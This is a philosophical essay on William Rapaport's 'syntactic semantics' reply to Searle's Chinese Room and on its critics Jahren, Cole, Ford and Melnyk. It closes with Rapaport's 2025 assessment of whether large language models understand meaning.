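Searle wrote that a calculator adding 6 and 3 doesn't know that the numeral "6" stands for the number six. Rapaport asked how we know this ourselves. He answered that we have a network of arithmetical concepts, and that a computer could have the same network, built on Peano's axioms. He accepted that nothing could force the computer to interpret the symbols as we do, but added that one person's concept of six needn't match another's either, and that all that matters is that we can count with them.

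This is a large concession, because the network determines where "6" comes in the series but not which number it stands for. Suppose the numerals stand for the even numbers, and "the next number" means "the number two higher". Then "0" still stands for zero, but "3" stands for six, "6" for twelve and "9" for eighteen. When the calculator prints "6 + 3 = 9", the result is still true, because twelve plus six is eighteen. The rest of arithmetic also works once we reinterpret multiplication in a similar way.

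This may not matter for arithmetic, where a number's place in the series is perhaps all there is to know about it. It matters more when we talk about people. Suppose a network contains the information that John is rich and speaks French. If two men called John fit this description and everything else in the network, nothing inside the network determines which of them it is about. Normally we would settle the question by finding out which John the speaker had met or heard of, and that is a fact about the outside world.

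Rapaport wrote in 2007 that a SNePS network whose words were in Japanese made him feel like Searle in the room, because he could manipulate it without knowing what it meant. He argued that the system only has to understand other things *with* its network, just as we don't need to understand our own neuron firings. He also thought he could make sense of the Japanese if he saw enough networks. He had learned the system behind Library of Congress catalogue numbers in this way, by using them to find books. In that case he could also look at the books, but he replied that what he saw was an image in his own mind.

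The AI pioneer John McCarthy told Rapaport that he would eventually arrive at the *correct* interpretation of the Japanese. Rapaport left the question open, and said it was enough to reach an interpretation that fitted all the evidence and could be corrected if more came in. This seems a reasonable standard for understanding, and people probably do no better. But it doesn't give Searle the intentionality he asked for, because an interpretation that fits all the evidence in the network can still be about the wrong John.

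## How did Searle and other philosophers receive the replies?

Searle kept the premise that Rapaport had attacked, that syntax is neither identical with semantics nor sufficient for it. His private comments on the beer cans were published in Rapaport's review. In 1991 he restated his argument in three premises, including this one. *Searle's Abstract Argument Against Strong AI* (Melnyk, 1996) quotes all three.

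By then Searle had also argued, in "Is the Brain a Digital Computer?" (1990), that we assign computation to physical systems rather than discover it in them, so syntax itself depends on an observer. If he was right, neuron firings are syntax only relative to an observer, and Rapaport can't explain understanding by saying that brains manipulate symbols. Searle's claim is probably too strong. A machine runs a program only if it would also respond correctly to inputs it never receives, and whether it would depends on the machine, not the observer.

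Other philosophers were slow to take up the replies. *Abacus* printed letters about Rapaport's article in its winter and spring issues of 1987, and in 1994 Eric Dietrich reprinted "Syntactic Semantics" in his collection *Thinking Computers and Virtual Persons*. The first seven works listed as citing "Searle's Experiments with Thought" in Cambridge University Press' *Crossref Citations* date from 1990 to 1996. Two are by Rapaport, two by Neal Jahren, and one each by Dale Jacquette, David Cole and Andrew Melnyk. Such lists are incomplete, but this one doesn't suggest that many philosophers responded quickly. Not all of these works answered Rapaport at length. Melnyk discussed him only in his notes, though some of his remarks there are sharp, whereas Jahren wrote a whole article against him.

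### Jahren's room

Jahren defended Searle against the example of the Korean scholar who knows Shakespeare only in translation, and devised a thought experiment like Searle's that met Rapaport's new specifications for an AI system. This was sensible, because if a person could carry out Rapaport's own kind of program and still not understand Chinese, Rapaport would find it harder to object that Searle had generalised from a single program.

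Jahren also gave a reason for thinking that the person's experience is relevant. Defenders of strong AI hold that a system has a mind if it does the right information processing. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, Jahren concludes from this that someone who does the same processing can "be the machine in the only theoretically relevant sense". According to Jahren, this person still wouldn't understand Chinese, because with everything in Chinese he couldn't tell whether an expression was a proper name, a property, a class or a subclass.

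Rapaport answered twenty years later, in an appendix to "Yes, She Was!", using the example of Cassie, a computer agent built on SNePS. When Cassie processes "Lucy is rich", a grammar written by the programmers determines that "Lucy" is handled as a name and "rich" as a word for a property. Cassie needs no concept of a proper name for this. Native speakers often lack such concepts too. Rapaport once asked a clerk in a French shop whether a certain noun was masculine or feminine. The clerk had no idea what he meant, but told him that one says "le portefeuille", not "la portefeuille".

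This answers the point about categories, since people can follow a grammar without knowing its terms. But the clerk also knew what a wallet was. Jahren's main requirement was that whoever understands a language must take its signs to stand for something else in the world. His example was the word "alligator", which he connected with images of the alligators he had seen at the Denver Zoo. He then imagined having no idea what an alligator was and carrying a message about one between two friends. The word would be connected to almost nothing, but he would still take it to stand for whatever his friends were talking about. Jahren asked whether a computer takes its stored information to stand for anything at all.

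Rapaport replied that in one sense it doesn't, because it has no direct access to outside things, though neither do we. In another sense it does, because it assumes there is an external world, which it represents with more nodes. But a node for "there is an external world" is one more symbol, and Jahren was asking how any symbol comes to stand for something. His example is also awkward for a theory that puts meaning inside the network. The messenger's network contains almost nothing about alligators, yet his message is about alligators, because he got the word from people who knew what it meant.

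Jahren and Rapaport also disagreed about the meaning of "red". Jahren described it as a set of links in the network, for example to "color" and "apple". Rapaport objected that this leaves out a crucial link, to a node that represents the sensation of redness. A node can represent that sensation in a program that sorts apples. Rapaport said he had been avoiding the further question of whether the system also has the sensation.

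### Whose point of view counts?

Rapaport thought that "being the machine" couldn't show Jahren whether the machine understands. To find out, the person would have to be himself and the machine at once, and compare the two. But he couldn't tell their experiences apart if they merged, and neither would have access to the other's if they stayed separate. Rapaport compared the person's report to sticking a pin into someone else, feeling nothing, and concluding that the other person felt nothing either.

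Cole had reached a similar position in a different way. In 1984 he had argued that the man in the room might understand Chinese even though he denies it in English. By 1991, according to Melnyk, Cole had apparently dropped this view and argued instead that running the program might produce a second person who understands Chinese. This version of the systems reply at least identifies who understands. It also fits Rapaport's point about the pin, since the man would have no more access to the second person's mind than to a neighbour's.

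In 2000 Rapaport went further and argued that the native speaker outside the room is the one qualified to judge. In *The Wizard of Oz*, the Munchkins take Dorothy for a witch because of her silver shoes, the white in her dress and the death of the wicked witch. Dorothy is sure she is an ordinary girl. Rapaport held that the Munchkins' view prevails because they are the experts on what counts as a witch in their country. He thought native speakers of Chinese are likewise the experts on what counts as understanding Chinese.

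The comparison confuses two kinds of authority. The Munchkins may decide what "witch" means, but they can still be wrong about whether Dorothy is one, especially if they have seen little more than her clothes. Likewise, a native speaker can tell good Chinese from bad without knowing what produced it. Rapaport has shown that the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the system understands Chinese, but neither does the native speaker's satisfaction with its answers.

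### Does Rapaport assume strong AI?

Jahren also objected more broadly that Rapaport's case persuades us only because it assumes the basic claims of strong AI. He said that Rapaport wrongly used "mentality" in a "suprapsychological" sense, to mean minds in general rather than minds like ours. If anything that does the right processing has a mind by definition, a computer can obviously have one.

Rapaport accepted the description. He wanted to know how thinking is possible, and left the study of human thinking to psychologists. But he did not accept every means of imitating people. He excluded a machine that looks up its answers in a table, because a finite table can't account for our ability to produce endless new sentences. He also excluded one that solves every mathematical problem in microseconds without error. Between these extremes, he counted two systems as equivalent if they give the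 same outputs for the same inputs, even if they work differently inside, like two algorithms for finding the greatest common divisor.

How far the charge of circularity holds depends on which of Rapaport's arguments we look at. His argument from implementation assumes that there is an algorithmic theory of cognition, but he acknowledged this, and in 2000 he called it a big "if". A conditional argument like this isn't circular, but it can't persuade Searle, who denied that following an algorithm could ever be enough for understanding.

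The argument about meaning starts from the premises that we have access only to our internal representations and that explanations of one language by another must end somewhere. Neither premise concerns computers, and someone could accept both and still think strong AI absurd. The assumption enters later, when Rapaport treats neuron firings and a computer's zeros and ones as symbols of the same sort. A neuron firing has a place in a pattern, but it also has physical effects, and Searle thought that such effects might matter to understanding. Rapaport's argument requires that they matter only by preserving the pattern, which is very nearly the claim of strong AI. Jahren was right about that step, on which the conclusion depends.

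His thought experiment counts against Rapaport only if nothing else understands Chinese when the person running the program doesn't, and defenders of the systems reply already deny that.

### Was Helen Keller in a Chinese Room?

Another dispute concerned Rapaport's definitions. In his paper on Helen Keller, who grew up deaf and blind, Rapaport described her as locked in a sort of Chinese Room. At a well house, she felt water while someone spelled "w-a-t-e-r" into her hand. On his account, she came to realise that everything has a name, and could sort her internal symbols into those for words, those for objects and those for the naming relation between them. Jason Ford replied in "Helen Keller Was Never in a Chinese Room" (2010), and Rapaport answered him in "Yes, She Was!"

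Ford pointed out that Keller could connect words with her experiences of things, but the room gives the person no chance to do this. Rapaport answered that it should, and that the input must include sights and other sensations as well as text, as in the robot reply. He denied believing that the person could come to understand hamburgers just by reading about them.

That is a significant concession, because Searle modelled his room on Schank's program, which took in only text. If reading isn't enough, Searle was right about the original room, and Rapaport is defending a differently equipped one.

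Rapaport had a fair complaint about how Searle equipped the robot. In Searle's version the camera delivers Chinese characters, and in 1990 Searle described a standard computer model of vision as printing out a sentence saying that a car is coming. Rapaport found this astounding, because a system that detects an oncoming car ought to get out of the way. A real system might encode the car as an array of coloured pixels and the word "car" as character codes, and a program could then link the two. This is a much better picture of machine vision, but it doesn't remove Searle's objection, because a list of pixel values would mean as little to the man in the room as a Chinese character. He could perhaps use the values to colour in a grid and recognise a car, but he would then be relying on his own eyes, not the program.

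Ford also argued that Rapaport and Searle were at cross purposes. For Searle, syntax consists of relations that hold among signs whatever the signs mean. Ford thought that Rapaport abandoned this notion by putting words and their meanings into one set, and so smuggled in rules that use meanings. Rapaport replied that joining the sets changes only our perspective, since the links among words, among concepts, and between the two all existed already.

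He illustrated this with "lawyer" and "attorney". We can explain why they are synonyms by linking both to one meaning, or we can ignore meanings and observe that the words are interchangeable in ordinary contexts, which is a fact about the words alone. The example shows that a relation of meaning can be reflected in how people use words, but not that the relation consists only of that use, because two words in an unknown script could be interchangeable without giving a reader any idea what either meant.

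Melnyk had made a similar complaint before Ford, finding Rapaport's suggestions about what Searle meant by "semantics" needlessly elaborate. He thought Searle surely just wanted to know how running a program ensures that a machine has states, such as beliefs, that are about the world. Rapaport answered Ford that if semantics means external relations of this kind, then nothing is sufficient for it, because neither people nor computers have access to external meanings.

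But Searle didn't require access to the link between a belief and what it is about. I can have a belief about Vienna without inspecting that link, as long as it exists. So Ford was right that Rapaport's claim doesn't contradict Searle's premise as Searle meant it. Rapaport can still argue that understanding doesn't require what Searle meant, which is the better way to put his case.

### Could a program include its links to the world?

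Melnyk agreed with Rapaport that Searle's argument fails, but he rejected a different premise, Searle's claim that programs are purely formal. He accepted that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics. In formal logic, for instance, we can give the letters any interpretation we like without changing the rules.

Melnyk attributed to Searle the view that a program is a set of rules of the form "if the machine is in state S1 and receives input I1, it must go into state S2 and give output O1". On this view, a machine runs the program if we can pair its physical states with the program's states so that the transitions match. The view doesn't restrict where the inputs come from. Melnyk suggested an alternative, on which the input states must also depend causally, in some specified way, on things outside the machine, so a computer without those connections wouldn't be running the program.

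Searle counted causal links between symbols and the world as an addition to the program, but Melnyk thought they can be part of running it. This would help Rapaport, who never quite settled whether symbols need such links. A drawback is that if we load the same code into two computers and connect a camera to only one, the other may not be running the program, which isn't how programmers talk. Melnyk also conceded that if we understand programs as Searle did, no program is sufficient for a mind.

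One of Melnyk's notes addresses the weakest point in Rapaport's comparison of computers with people. Rapaport had argued that brain states acquire meaning somehow, so computers might acquire it in the same way. "Fair enough," Melnyk wrote, but he asked whether brains acquire it solely by running a program. If they don't, a computer could acquire meaning as brains do, and Searle would still be right that running a program isn't enough.

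### The argument from semantics applied to language models

In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, Rapaport (2025) considered how the argument from semantics applies to large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. He set aside the argument from biology on the grounds that nobody had yet argued that these models lack intelligence because they are not biological. He restated the argument from semantics with "an LLM" in place of "computer programs", and again rejected the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

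Rapaport concluded that language models don't yet have the syntactic semantics needed for full understanding, because not all syntax is of the right kind. The models have distributional semantics, which relies on the fact that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. Rapaport thought they lacked symbols for concepts and things, and symbols that relate words to these. He called the missing items "avatars" of external objects. He allowed that models linked to image programs could begin to acquire them, so his conclusion applies mainly to models that handle only text. Even for those, it is a claim about what training produces inside a model, and we would have to examine the models to test it.

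He also disagreed with those who think the task impossible. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020, with a thought experiment about an octopus, that a system exposed only to the form of language can't learn meaning. The octopus never sees what people are talking about, so it couldn't pick out the objects if someone presented them. Rapaport replied that people often work out an unfamiliar word from its context in a book. They do, but they already understand most of the other words. His better reply was that the octopus is limited by what it receives, and might come to understand if it could see the objects as well.

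Rapaport's verdict is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2000. If the native speaker outside the room decides whether there is understanding inside, a model that satisfies its users should count as understanding, whatever symbols it lacks. By 2025 Rapaport distinguished "credulous" judges, ordinary people having a conversation, from "incredulous" ones, experts who probe for what is missing. He still held that only the output matters for passing a Turing test. But he attributed the models' lack of full understanding to what is missing inside them, which no judge can observe from a conversation.

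Rapaport used the example of a "Whale Room" to show what he thought a model would need in order to understand. Sperm whales exchange patterned sequences of clicks, and researchers hope to train a model to predict them well enough to produce sequences that a whale would find convincing. Rapaport thought that such a model wouldn't understand the clicks, partly because it would have no avatars of the things that interest whales. He argued that a model with a full syntactic semantics for clicks would understand them, even if the people listening did not.
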